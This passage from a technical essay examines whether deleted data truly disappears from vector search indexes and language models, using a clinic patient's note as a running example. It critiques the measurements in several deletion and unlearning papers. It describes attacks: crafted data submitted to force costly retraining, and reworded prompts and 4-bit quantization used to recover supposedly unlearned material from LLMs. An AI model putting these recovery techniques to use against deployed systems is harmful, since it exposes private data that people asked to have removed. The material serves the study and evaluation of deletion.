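If the clinic overwrites or encrypts Keller's embedding, the HNSW graph around it stays the same. Some links between other notes exist or are missing because her note was there. A search for a different patient's note might therefore take a different route through the graph, and perhaps return different notes, than if the clinic had never stored Keller's.

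### How one note changes its neighbors' links

Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, introduced the HNSW graph. Their program adds a note in four steps:

1. It draws a random number that determines the highest layer in which the note will appear.
2. It searches the graph for the notes closest to the new one.
3. It links the new note to some of these, in both directions.
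4. If any of those neighbors now has more links than the limit, the program chooses that neighbor's links again and drops the surplus.

The fourth step is the hardest to reverse. Suppose embeddings had only one number, with note A at 0, B at 4 and C at 9, and each note could have at most two links. The clinic then adds Keller's note at −2, and the program links it to A and B. A now has three links, so the program keeps the two shortest and drops the one to C.

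| State of the graph | A's links |
|---|---|
| Before Keller's note | B, C |
| With Keller's note | Keller, B |
| After the clinic hides it | Keller (hidden), B |
| After the clinic removes it and its links | B |
| If the clinic had never added it | B, C |

Neither kind of deletion restores the link from A to C. A search can still get from A to C through B, but in a large graph it might stop before reaching C. Notes the clinic added after Keller's can also have different links than they would have had without hers, because the program chose those links by searching a graph that contained her note.

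Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, measured how deletion affects search accuracy. In one test, they kept 500,000 embeddings in an HNSW index and repeatedly replaced 100,000 of them. Accuracy was the share of queries for which the true nearest neighbor was among the ten results. Rebuilding the graph each time gave the best accuracy. When they removed embeddings along with their links, accuracy settled at around 82%. When they only hid the embeddings, accuracy kept falling. Part of that decline probably came from shorter result lists rather than from the links, because their program chose ten results and then removed the hidden ones. They also replaced a fifth of the index at a time, so deleting one record would have a far smaller effect.

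A database can repair the graph when it removes a note. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes linking all of the removed note's neighbors to one another. This protects accuracy, but it does so by making searches equivalent to those on the old graph, which contained Keller's note.

### History independence

A data structure is history-independent if its stored form reveals nothing about past operations beyond what its current contents reveal. Formally, any two sequences of operations that produce the same contents must also produce the same probability distribution over stored forms.

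A sorted list meets this standard. If someone adds 3, 8 and 5 and then deletes 5, the list is "3, 8", as if 5 had never been in it. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of a structure that fails the standard, a dictionary that deletes an entry by marking it "deleted". Lookups work correctly, but all the data is still there. Cassandra's tombstones are similar until compaction removes them and the data they hide.

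An HNSW graph isn't history-independent even without deletions, because insertion order affects its links. Malkov and Yashunin mention that this order slightly affects performance. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) warns that it can matter in practice when the content changes over time, for example when a shop adds new product categories.

Other kinds of index come closer to real erasure. In its simplest form, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) sorts embeddings into groups using random rules chosen before any data arrives, so removing one embedding doesn't affect where the others are. *Unfolded Self-Reconstruction LSH* (2023) found that three indexes of this general kind deleted records much faster than three popular ones that had to be retrained after each deletion. The paper's own design uses the average length of all the embeddings, so it has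 to recalculate that average when a record is deleted.

The disadvantage is slower or less accurate search. According to Martinico, Nardini and colleagues (2026), in *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo*, hashing methods scan most of the data or need a lot of extra memory when embeddings have many dimensions.

### Two formal definitions of deletion

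Garg and colleagues use history independence as a way to meet their "leave no trace" standard. Let S be the company's memory and V everything that other parties have seen, after Keller has deleted her data. S₀ and V₀ are the same things in the run without her. The company is "deletion-compliant" if, for every test D that outputs 0 or 1,

|P(D(S, V) = 1) − P(D(S₀, V₀) = 1)| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small, so no test can tell the two runs apart.

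Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that this definition combines deletion with privacy. Theirs needs only the run in which Keller deletes her data. It asks whether a program, called a simulator, could reconstruct the company's memory from what the other parties exchanged with the company:

|P(D(S, V) = 1) − P(D(Sim(V), V) = 1)| ≤ ε

If it can, the memory contains nothing about Keller that the others' messages don't already reveal.

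Suppose Keller posts on the clinic's message board, and deletes the post after another patient has read it. The clinic fails the stricter definition, just as it would if it had passed her note to an insurer. It still meets the weaker definition if it keeps the posts in a history-independent list.

A company could meet the weaker definition by sending its entire memory to every user, since the simulator could then copy it. Godin and Lamontagne accept this loophole because they assume the company is honest. They also prove that a company that meets the weaker definition and keeps each user's data private from other users meets the stronger one too, with a slightly larger ε.

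Encrypting data and then destroying the key does not easily satisfy either definition. If the clinic does this to Keller's embedding, the unreadable bytes still take up space that would otherwise be free, which reveals that something was there. Godin and Lamontagne suggest letting the simulator know the sizes of the deleted messages, but they leave this for future work.

An HNSW index that only hides Keller's note meets neither definition, because her embedding and its links are still in memory. An index rebuilt from the remaining notes, in their original order and with new random layers, could meet the weaker definition. Whether other people's search results differ is a narrower question, because two different graphs can return the same notes.

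### The Ghost Echoes experiment

In *Ghost Echoes* (August 2026), Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues tried to measure the effect of deleted records on search results. The paper comes from the same college as *Ghost Vectors*, which recovered deleted embeddings from disk.

The researchers stored 500 invented patient records in ChromaDB and chose 18 of them as targets. For each target, they adjusted a query until the target was the top result, and saved the top five results. They then deleted the target and ran the query again. With three random seeds, this gave 54 comparisons.

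They averaged the top five embeddings once before the deletion and once after, and measured the distance between the two averages, which they call drift. They also measured vocabulary change, the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two sets of results. As a control, they deleted a similar record that was outside the original top five.

| Record deleted | Median drift | Median change in vocabulary |
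|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.1522 | 0.285 |
| Similar record outside the top five | 0.0412 | 0.095 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the target caused more drift than the control in 53 of the 54 pairs. The researchers conclude that the deleted target still influences searches through the links it left behind.

### What an index without the record would return

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the experiment compares results before and after the deletion. The target was at the top of the first list and can't be in the second, so the results have to change. The control record was never in the list, so deleting it should change little or nothing. Even a perfect deletion would therefore produce more drift for the target than for the control in nearly every pair.

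The paper's own worked example has this problem. It uses embeddings of two numbers and a search that returns three results. The last row of the table, which isn't in the paper, adds an index that never held the deleted record:

| Index | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.800, 0.233) |
| After deletion of (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |
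| Never held (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |

The drift from the first row to the second is about 0.188, which the paper attributes to the record's old links. But an index that never held the record can return the same three results as the second row. In that case, the residual influence, which is the difference between the second and third rows, is zero.

Replacement could also explain the size of the measured drift. If one new record takes the target's place and the other four results stay, the average moves by a fifth of the distance between the two embeddings. A drift of 0.1522 would then correspond to a distance of 0.76, or a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which seems plausible for two records on similar subjects.

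The best evidence for this explanation comes from a full rebuild. When the researchers built a new index without the deleted records, the median drift was again 0.1522, with the same confidence interval. The new graph had never contained the target, so the target's old links can't have caused the drift.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues instead say that a rebuild gives a correct graph for the remaining records but can't restore the layout that would have existed without the deleted record. But the way to create that layout is to build the index from only the remaining records, which is what a rebuild does. The insertion order and random layers might differ, but the researchers could have kept the order the same, and the layers vary between any two builds.

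The researchers also added 2,500 new records close to a deleted target, and a score for how well the search still returned the original results fell from 1 to 0. They take this as a sign that new records make the damage worse. However, an index that had never held the target would probably also return the new records, because so many of them were near the query.

The control's drift of 0.0412 is harder to explain. Deleting a record outside the top five wouldn't change the results of an exact top-five search, and this search should have been close to exact because it kept 64 candidates at a time from a collection of only 500. The drift could be a real effect of the graph, but this is another before-and-after comparison, so it can't show whether the deletion moved the results closer to or further from those of an index that never contained the record.

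The experiment shows that someone who runs the same query before and after a deletion can learn that a record has been removed. With five queries, the researchers detected the deletion 61.1% of the time. A daily total that falls when the clinic removes a bill leaks information in the same way. This leak is a failure under Garg and colleagues' definition, which counts the earlier results as part of what outsiders saw, but not under Godin and Lamontagne's. Outsiders would still have the earlier results even if the graph were repaired.

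### What a drift of 0.0012 means

One proposed repair method saves the neighbors' links before the database inserts a record and restores them when someone deletes it. In the example with notes A, B and C, this would restore A's link to C. The method is sensible, but it doesn't undo the choices the database made for notes added later.

The paper reports that the method reduced the median drift from 0.1522 to 0.0012, and describes this as a 99% reduction in residual influence. But successful deletion should cause drift, because another record has to take the target's place in the results. If only one result changed, a drift of 0.0012 would mean the replacement was within 0.006 of the target, making the two embeddings almost identical. Each record had its own alias and personal details, so near-copies of most targets are unlikely, and restoring links can't create them.

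The target may still have been in the results, or the researchers may have compared the repaired index with one that had never held the target. The paper doesn't describe the test in enough detail to tell. Comparing the two indexes would be good evidence for the method, but then the 0.0012 wouldn't be comparable with the 0.1522.

### Searches through hidden records

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii and colleagues counted how many distances a search calculates. They put 1,000 Wikipedia embeddings into a FAISS index, chose 50 for deletion, and ran 100 queries close to each of the 50.

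| State of the index | Distance calculations per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 672.7 | 34.8 µs |
| 50 embeddings hidden | 672.7 | 34.8 µs |
| 50 embeddings "truly" deleted | 669.9 | 33.3 µs |

The first two rows are good evidence that searches still pass through hidden embeddings. The number of distance calculations differs by only 0.4% between hiding and true deletion, and the cause is unclear. This type of FAISS index can't delete anything, and the researchers don't explain how they removed the embeddings. If they rebuilt the index from the remaining 950 embeddings, the new graph was smaller and probably had different links, and either could account for the difference.

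They suggest that an attacker could use the 1.5-microsecond timing difference to find out whether a record was hidden or removed. Over a network, ordinary delays would normally hide a difference that small. *Ghost Echoes* reports that queries to cloud databases took 15.69 milliseconds longer after deletions and also attributes this to leftover links. That increase is about 10,000 times the 1.5-microsecond difference, so it probably has another cause.

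*Ghost Vectors* reports that 95% of search results differed between hiding records and truly deleting them. The 95% refers to sets of neighbors in the paper's text but to individual neighbors in its table. If it refers to sets, one changed neighbor is enough for a whole set to count as different. The queries were so close to the deleted embeddings that this could happen nearly every time if the results after hiding still included the deleted embedding or were one result short.

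If 95% of the neighbors changed, the cause may be that FAISS numbers embeddings in the order it receives them. Removing 50 at random from 1,000 and rebuilding would give about 98% of the others a new number, so comparing the numbers directly would show a change almost everywhere.

Neither study compares two indexes built independently without the deleted records. Such indexes can also differ, because Malkov and Yashunin's method draws each record's highest layer at random. Unless the 95% is higher than the normal variation between builds, it doesn't show that deleted records influence searches.

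### How to measure residual influence

The clinic could measure the influence of Keller's note like this:

1. Build 100 indexes that include her note, each with new random layers, and delete it from all of them using the method under test.
2. Build 100 indexes without her note, adding the other notes in the same order.
3. Run the same queries on all 200 indexes after the deletions. Some should be close to her note, and others should be typical questions from doctors.
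4. Compare the indexes in pairs, and record the share of queries for which the top five results differ.

Let B be the average share for pairs with one index of each kind. W₁ is the average for two indexes that never held the note, and W₂ is the average for two from which the clinic deleted it. Then

influence = B − (W₁ + W₂) / 2

If W₁, W₂ and B are all 4%, the test detects no influence on the results. If B is 10% instead, the influence is six percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the clinic can shuffle the labels "deleted" and "never held" among the 200 indexes many times, recalculate the influence each time, and count how often it is at least six points.

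Mukkuzhi and colleagues may already have the data for a rough version of this test. They could compare each query's results after an ordinary deletion with its results from their rebuilt indexes. A larger collection would be better, though, because a search of only 500 records produces few errors.

A deleted note can change the results only when the search is inexact. An exact search compares the query with every remaining note, so the links make no difference. If the clinic's searches return the true top five for 99% of queries, both after the deletion and in an index that never held Keller's note, then the two indexes' results can differ on at most 2% of queries. The clinic can lower that limit by making each search consider more candidates, which takes longer.

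## Approximate unlearning: editing the weights

Rebuilding a search index without Keller's note is fairly cheap, but retraining a large language model without it may cost more than the clinic can afford. Most research on unlearning is therefore about ways to edit the existing model's weights. Such edits have been proven to work for some simple models but not for language models, where an edit may only stop the model from repeating a text.

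### Removing a record from a linear model

Suppose the clinic predicts how many days patients take to recover from an operation, and its model is a single number, w, used for everyone. The model is trained on three patients, who took 2, 4 and 9 days. Keller took 9. Training sets w to 5, the average, because that gives the smallest total squared error.

If the program halves the squared errors, each patient's gradient is w minus their number of days: 3, 1 and −4. These add up to zero because w is at the minimum. Without Keller's −4 they add up to 4, so w is now too high. A Newton step finds how far to move by dividing by the curvature, the rate at which the total gradient changes as w changes. With two patients left, the curvature is 2:

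new w = 5 + (−4) / 2 = 3

This is the average of 2 and 4, so the edit gives exactly the same model as retraining.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use the same step for linear models with many weights:

new w = w + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the gradient of the loss on the removed record, and H is a matrix of the loss's curvatures on the remaining records. Training also uses regularization, a penalty on large weights. This penalty gives the loss a single lowest point and guarantees that H has an inverse.

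The step is exact for squared errors. In logistic regression, which the clinic might use to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step slightly misses the new minimum. Guo and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the number of records grows. A second Newton step also reduces it. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models with about as many weights as records. If both numbers grow a hundredfold, the error left after one step shrinks by a factor of 10, and the error left after two steps shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

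### Hiding the remaining error

Even a tiny error in the edit can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Suppose one weight depends only on Keller's record, so that it would be exactly zero in a model trained without that record. If the edit leaves the weight at 0.0001, anyone who reads the weights can tell that her record was used.

Guo and colleagues therefore add noise during training. They draw a random list of numbers b, with standard deviation σ, and minimize

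loss(w) + b · w

After the Newton step, a small gradient u remains, so the edited weights exactly minimize the loss for a slightly different list, b − u. If u is small compared with σ, someone who inspects the weights can't tell whether the clinic drew b and edited Keller out, or drew b − u and never had her record. This gives the ε and δ guarantee of approximate unlearning.

The errors add up over many deletions, so the program keeps a running upper bound on them and retrains the model when the bound passes

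σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.23σ. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. In a test on scene photographs, adding enough noise to allow more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Deleting unusual records reaches the limit sooner because they affect the weights more.

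*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) compared this method with two others. This method was the fastest overall, but one that calculates its step from the remaining data came closer to retraining. All the trade-offs were much sharper when deletions were chosen to be difficult than when they were random.

### An attack that makes deletion slow

The guarantee doesn't limit how long removal takes, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) consider an attacker who submits slightly altered data through several accounts and later asks for its deletion. The changes are small enough to escape a manual check but are designed to maximize the computation needed to remove the data.

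For each deletion, the program adds this to its running bound:

γ × ‖X‖ × ‖s‖ × ‖Xs‖

Here s is the Newton step, X is the table of remaining records, and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. The attacker searches for data that make the product large. In the worst case, the attacker knows the model and everyone else's data, but not the random list b. A less informed attacker can use similar data from elsewhere.

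When the bound passes its limit, the company has to retrain. If the attacker can trigger this often enough, the company loses most of the time savings it hoped for, although the deletions still meet the guarantee.

### Why the proof doesn't cover deep networks

The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining without Keller's note could end at one far from where a Newton step would land. H would also have 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), early methods of this kind generally fail at the scale of modern language models.

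The clinic could still use certified removal for part of a system. If it trains only a linear classifier on the output of a public model that never saw its patients' notes, it has to edit only the classifier. The photograph test worked this way. This approach doesn't help with a language model that the clinic trained on the notes.

Another option is to train the whole network with differential privacy, which limits every record's influence from the start. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing one record may then require no change to the model. But the guarantee weakens as requests accumulate. If ε is 0.1 for one record, the standard bound for 50 records is ε = 5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 148. Strong privacy also makes models much less accurate.

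### What the unlearning losses reward

For language models, researchers mostly fine-tune the existing weights with a loss that is meant to produce forgetting.

**Gradient ascent** runs training in reverse on the forget set. It minimizes

L = average of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. The loss rewards making Keller's exact note less likely. It doesn't subtract the gradients from the original training, because the program calculates new ones from the current weights. There is also no natural point to stop, since log p can fall forever, and the model may lose its other abilities along the way. Developers usually add a second loss that rewards good performance on the retain set, or one that keeps the model's predictions there close to those of the original.

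**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** weakens the push as it takes effect. If p₀ is the original model's probability for the text, the loss for one text is

L = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start, p equals p₀ and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. It fades as p falls. With β = 0.1, it drops to about 2% of its initial strength once the text is 10²⁰ times less likely than before. Because p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, a 200-token note reaches that point when each token is only about 21% less likely on average. The push can therefore nearly stop before the note is thoroughly forgotten. A variant called SimNPO corrects for length.

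**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Its loss is

L = ‖a(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖a(retain text) − a₀(retain text)‖²

Here a is the activation in a chosen layer, a₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings. The loss is lower when that layer produces noise on text about the forgotten subject and behaves as before on all other text.

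| Method | What it rewards | Could the old information survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A lower probability for the exact text | Yes, for example in paraphrases |
| NPO | The same, until the text is much less likely than before | Yes, for example in paraphrases |
| RMU | Random activations on the forgotten subject | Yes, for example in layers it doesn't change |

None of these losses requires the model to erase what it learned. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss evidence that gradient ascent and NPO can move probability from the forbidden sentence to paraphrases of it. A model might stop completing "Maria Keller has" with "sarcoidosis" but still write that doctors found sarcoidosis in Ms. Keller's lungs.

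Researchers disagree about how to classify the methods. *SoK* classifies gradient ascent and NPO as intended to remove knowledge and RMU as intended to suppress it, but acknowledges that the removal methods may only suppress it in practice. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation. Their classification fits the losses better because it depends on what the losses reward rather than on what their designers intended.

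Newer methods change the target. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) argues that the usual losses specify what to make less likely but not what the model should do instead. Its method compares each token of the forgotten text with the model's most likely alternatives, and stops when few of the original tokens are still more likely than those alternatives. If 36 tokens in a 40-token passage each have a probability of at most 0.5, the chance of reciting the whole passage is at most 0.5³⁶, or about one in 69 billion. This limit is useful, but it doesn't cover paraphrases. It also doesn't account for the many ordinary phrases in the note that would still be likely under a model retrained without it.

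*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers that seem to store the knowledge to be removed, then pushes the activations there away from their original values. It filters out changes that would affect the retain set, and reports a drop in general ability of only 3.1% on one benchmark and 1.7% on another. Choosing the layers this way makes the edit more precise, but the training objective is still to change activations, which can leave recoverable information behind.

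### How rounding can undo an edit

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. This process, quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest of a small number of values. With N bits, the distance between neighboring values is

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

If the weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, the step is 0.0125 at 4 bits and 0.00078 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight by 0.001, from 0.0300 to 0.0290:

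| Precision | Original weight, rounded | Edited weight, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 8 bits | 0.0297 | 0.0289 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits erases the edit in most of them. The rounding points are 0.0125 apart, so if weights are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.001 alters the stored value in 0.001 / 0.0125 = 8% of cases. At 8 bits the points are less than 0.001 apart, so the same change always alters the stored value.

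*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had learned the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. With unlearning methods that also protected performance on the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table gives scores for continuing passages from the novels, where 100 means a perfect match.

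| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, predictions kept close to the original | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

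Rounding didn't help the retrained model reproduce the novels, so the edited model's jump from 13.0 to 75.6 must come from information that was still in its weights. At full precision, the two models had looked almost the same. Rounding didn't restore the novels after gradient ascent alone, but only because that method had wrecked the model, which also scored zero on the material it was supposed to retain.

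The results for news articles are less clear. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54%, apparently as a share of the original model's full-precision score. But rounding the original model lowers its score from 58.4 to 34.2, and the edited models recovered about 92% of that lower score. However, a model retrained without the articles and then rounded scored 18.5, so much of the 34.2 isn't evidence of memory.

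### Why rounding has this effect

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how small the edits are. Developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights round to the same value as before. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this for one unlearned model. The weights had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% hadn't changed at all. At 4 bits, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original.

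That can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same for about 99% of the weights at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues saw almost no recovery. Part of the difference may come from the rounding method. Mishra and Mehreen used one step size for the whole model or for each large block of weights, which gave a very coarse step of 0.268 at 4 bits, whereas smaller blocks allow finer steps.

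Rounding also preserves an edit on average. In the example with a step of 0.0125, the 8% of weights that change move by a full step, which is 12.5 times the intended change, so the average change is still 0.001. But rounding also shifts each weight by up to 0.00625 in either direction, and this noise can disrupt a delicate edit. Wang and colleagues found that forgetting depends on the weights staying in a narrow region, while performance on the retain set tolerates larger shifts. Their explanation is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, since a small edit is likely to be delicate.

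### Edits that survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defense called SURE, which makes larger changes but only in the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning, so that training accounts for the noise it adds. They update only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

The scores below are for 4-bit models on the news articles. The first three rows are averages of Wang and colleagues' results for four versions of gradient ascent and NPO that protect the retain set. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues.

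| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| SURE | 20.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.0 | 31.2 | 35.1 |
| Retrained | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both defenses bring scores on forgotten articles close to the retrained model's, but they do too much damage elsewhere. With the newer method, the model scores about three quarters as high as the retrained model on articles it was supposed to remember. SURE can also have severe side effects. In one test on the novels, a model's score for truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

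Mishra and Mehreen's defense requires the model's outputs on forgotten texts to differ from the original outputs by a minimum amount. They report that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on news articles don't support this. The 4-bit model scored 24.4 for continuing forgotten articles without the defense, and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. A likely reason is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in output, so no single weight has to move far enough to survive rounding.

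Surviving quantization is a fairly weak test of unlearning, because rounding is a routine step that doesn't target the forgotten text. Someone could choose prompts or further training specifically to recover it.

### Can an edit match retraining?

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large class of edits can't, in general, match retraining. The argument covers "local" methods, which use only gradients from the forget set, applied to models trained in stages, as most language models are.

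Two models that learn from the same datasets in a different order end up with slightly different weights. If both are judged against a single retrained model, a successful edit has to bring their weights together, but gradient ascent drives them apart. In a linear model with squared errors, each step multiplies the gap by a fixed factor greater than one in the directions that the forget set affects. If the gap starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% a step, it is 1.17 after 50 steps. Eventually, at least one of the models must be far from the retrained one.

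One objection is that each model should have its own reference, retrained in the same order as the original. This standard is fairer, but at least one edited model will still eventually drift from its reference, because the gap between the edited models keeps growing while the references stay a fixed distance apart. A stronger objection is that developers stop after a few steps, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good match at that point.

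Yu and colleagues ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one of them, a set of polite refusals to harmful requests. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the models that had learned the refusals last were the slowest to forget them. The damage to the models' mathematical ability also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. Someone who downloads a model without knowing its training history therefore can't predict how unlearning will affect it.

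The argument shows that the forget set and the current weights can contain too little information to work out what retraining would have produced. It doesn't apply to certified removal, to models designed for later deletion, or to methods that also use the retain set, as many practical versions of gradient ascent and NPO do.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed conflicting definitions of "machine unlearning". Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for attempts to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set contains only examples.

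Suppose Keller's diagnosis appears in her visit note and in a referral letter for her brother, and the clinic puts only the note in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues' standard is a model trained without the note, which may still have learned her diagnosis from the letter. If the aim is to unlearn the diagnosis in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense, the standard is a model trained without either document, even though the clinic supplied only the note.

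These aims need different tests. One common test checks whether an attacker can tell that a particular text was in the training data. It suits the removal of a single note, but a model could pass it for the note and still output the diagnosis it learned from the letter. Methods can also succeed at one aim and fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when the forget set contained every bad example but failed badly when it contained only some of them.

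Yoon and colleagues mainly object to benchmarks that reward a model for not answering. WMDP, for example, measures whether a model gets worse at answering questions about dangerous subjects, and has no retrained model for comparison. They also warn about skills that a model gains from the forget set. If a company trained a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, the model could refuse to repeat any of them and still be better at mathematics because of them. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition of unlearning, the model must lose that advantage too.

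Critics can reply that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment, as long as researchers identify it and explain its limits. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with clear qualifiers. The two proposals are therefore more similar than they seem, since both define success by comparison with a model that never saw the data. It matters more to Keller that the clinic names this reference model than which of the two words it uses.

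### How far the comparison with a tombstone goes

Like a tombstone, an edit to the weights can change what users see before the information is gone. A routine process such as rounding the weights can then bring the information back, much as a deleted row can return in Cassandra.

Tombstones most closely resemble unlearning methods that leave the original weights unchanged. Some of these methods filter the model's output, and others attach a small module that redirects its activations. Removing the filter or module restores the original model, just as ignoring a tombstone makes the older row readable again.

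Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are different because they overwrite some of the weights. No separate record of the old values remains unless the clinic keeps an earlier copy of the model.

This also means no background process like compaction can finish the deletion. Running gradient ascent longer may damage what the model learned from other patients' notes before it removes everything the model learned from Keller's.

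## Tests that try to recover what a language model has unlearned

Researchers test whether an edited model still contains what it was meant to forget by trying to recover the material. They change the questions, train the model a little more, or alter its activations while it runs. These tests often produce something that looks like the forgotten material, but researchers can't easily tell whether the model retained it, guessed it, or learned it during the test.

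### Altered questions about invented authors

TOFU, a standard test for unlearning, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can learn about them only by training on TOFU. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the whole set. They then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

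The main measure of success, Forget Quality, compares the edited model with one trained only on the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, a program calculates how probable some wrong answers are under each model, relative to a correct one. It then compares the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

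Three methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999: NPO, its variant SimNPO, and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. With only 40 questions about the two forgotten authors, a score of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of 12.5 percentage points, and the test wouldn't reject a match at the usual 5% level until the gap reached 32.5 points. The scores therefore can't be read as percentages of the way to retraining.

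The same property distorts the results for two methods that leave the weights unchanged and only add to the prompt. One of them, ICUL, scored 0.405 with 2 forgotten authors and 0.006 with 20, and the researchers conclude that it breaks down as the forget set grows. But these scores are p-values, and a gap of the same size produces a lower p-value in a larger sample. The scores imply that ICUL's gap narrowed from 20 points to about 12.

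The researchers left these two methods out of the next stage, which tried to recover the information about the two forgotten authors. A second language model reworded each of the 40 questions in eight general styles, such as giving a reason for the request or presenting it as a text to complete. When an attempt failed, the second model tried a new wording. A third model compared each answer with the correct one and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

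| Method | Forget Quality | Success rate of altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |

Microsoft's post about the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (November 2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The table shows a gap, but the altered wording may not be the main cause, because Forget Quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, while the success rate depends on what the model writes. The plainest of the eight styles, which mostly asked for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The researchers don't report a success rate for the original questions, and that rate might have been nearly as high.

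Questions in seven other languages seemed to recover very little. Leaks made up 2.95% of answers, this time measured by ROUGE-L, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference text. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference texts were in English, a correct answer in Arabic would have shared almost no words with them, so the low rate would be weak evidence of forgetting.

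### What a model that never saw the authors would score

Some of the recovered answers are too specific to be guesses and must have been memorized. When asked how one author's parents had influenced his writing, the model edited with NPO reproduced a 27-word sentence from the forgotten data exactly, so NPO had left some of that data recoverable.

Other answers are much weaker evidence. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but his surname means "the Kuwaiti". In another example, a model correctly stated that he is male.

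Wrong answers could also count as leaks. The forgotten data lists his parents' occupations as florist and game developer. The edited model's answer listed them as architect and journalist, but still received a leakage score of 0.739. The two sentences have 14 and 15 words and share 11 in the same order, so their ROUGE-L is 22/29, or 0.76.

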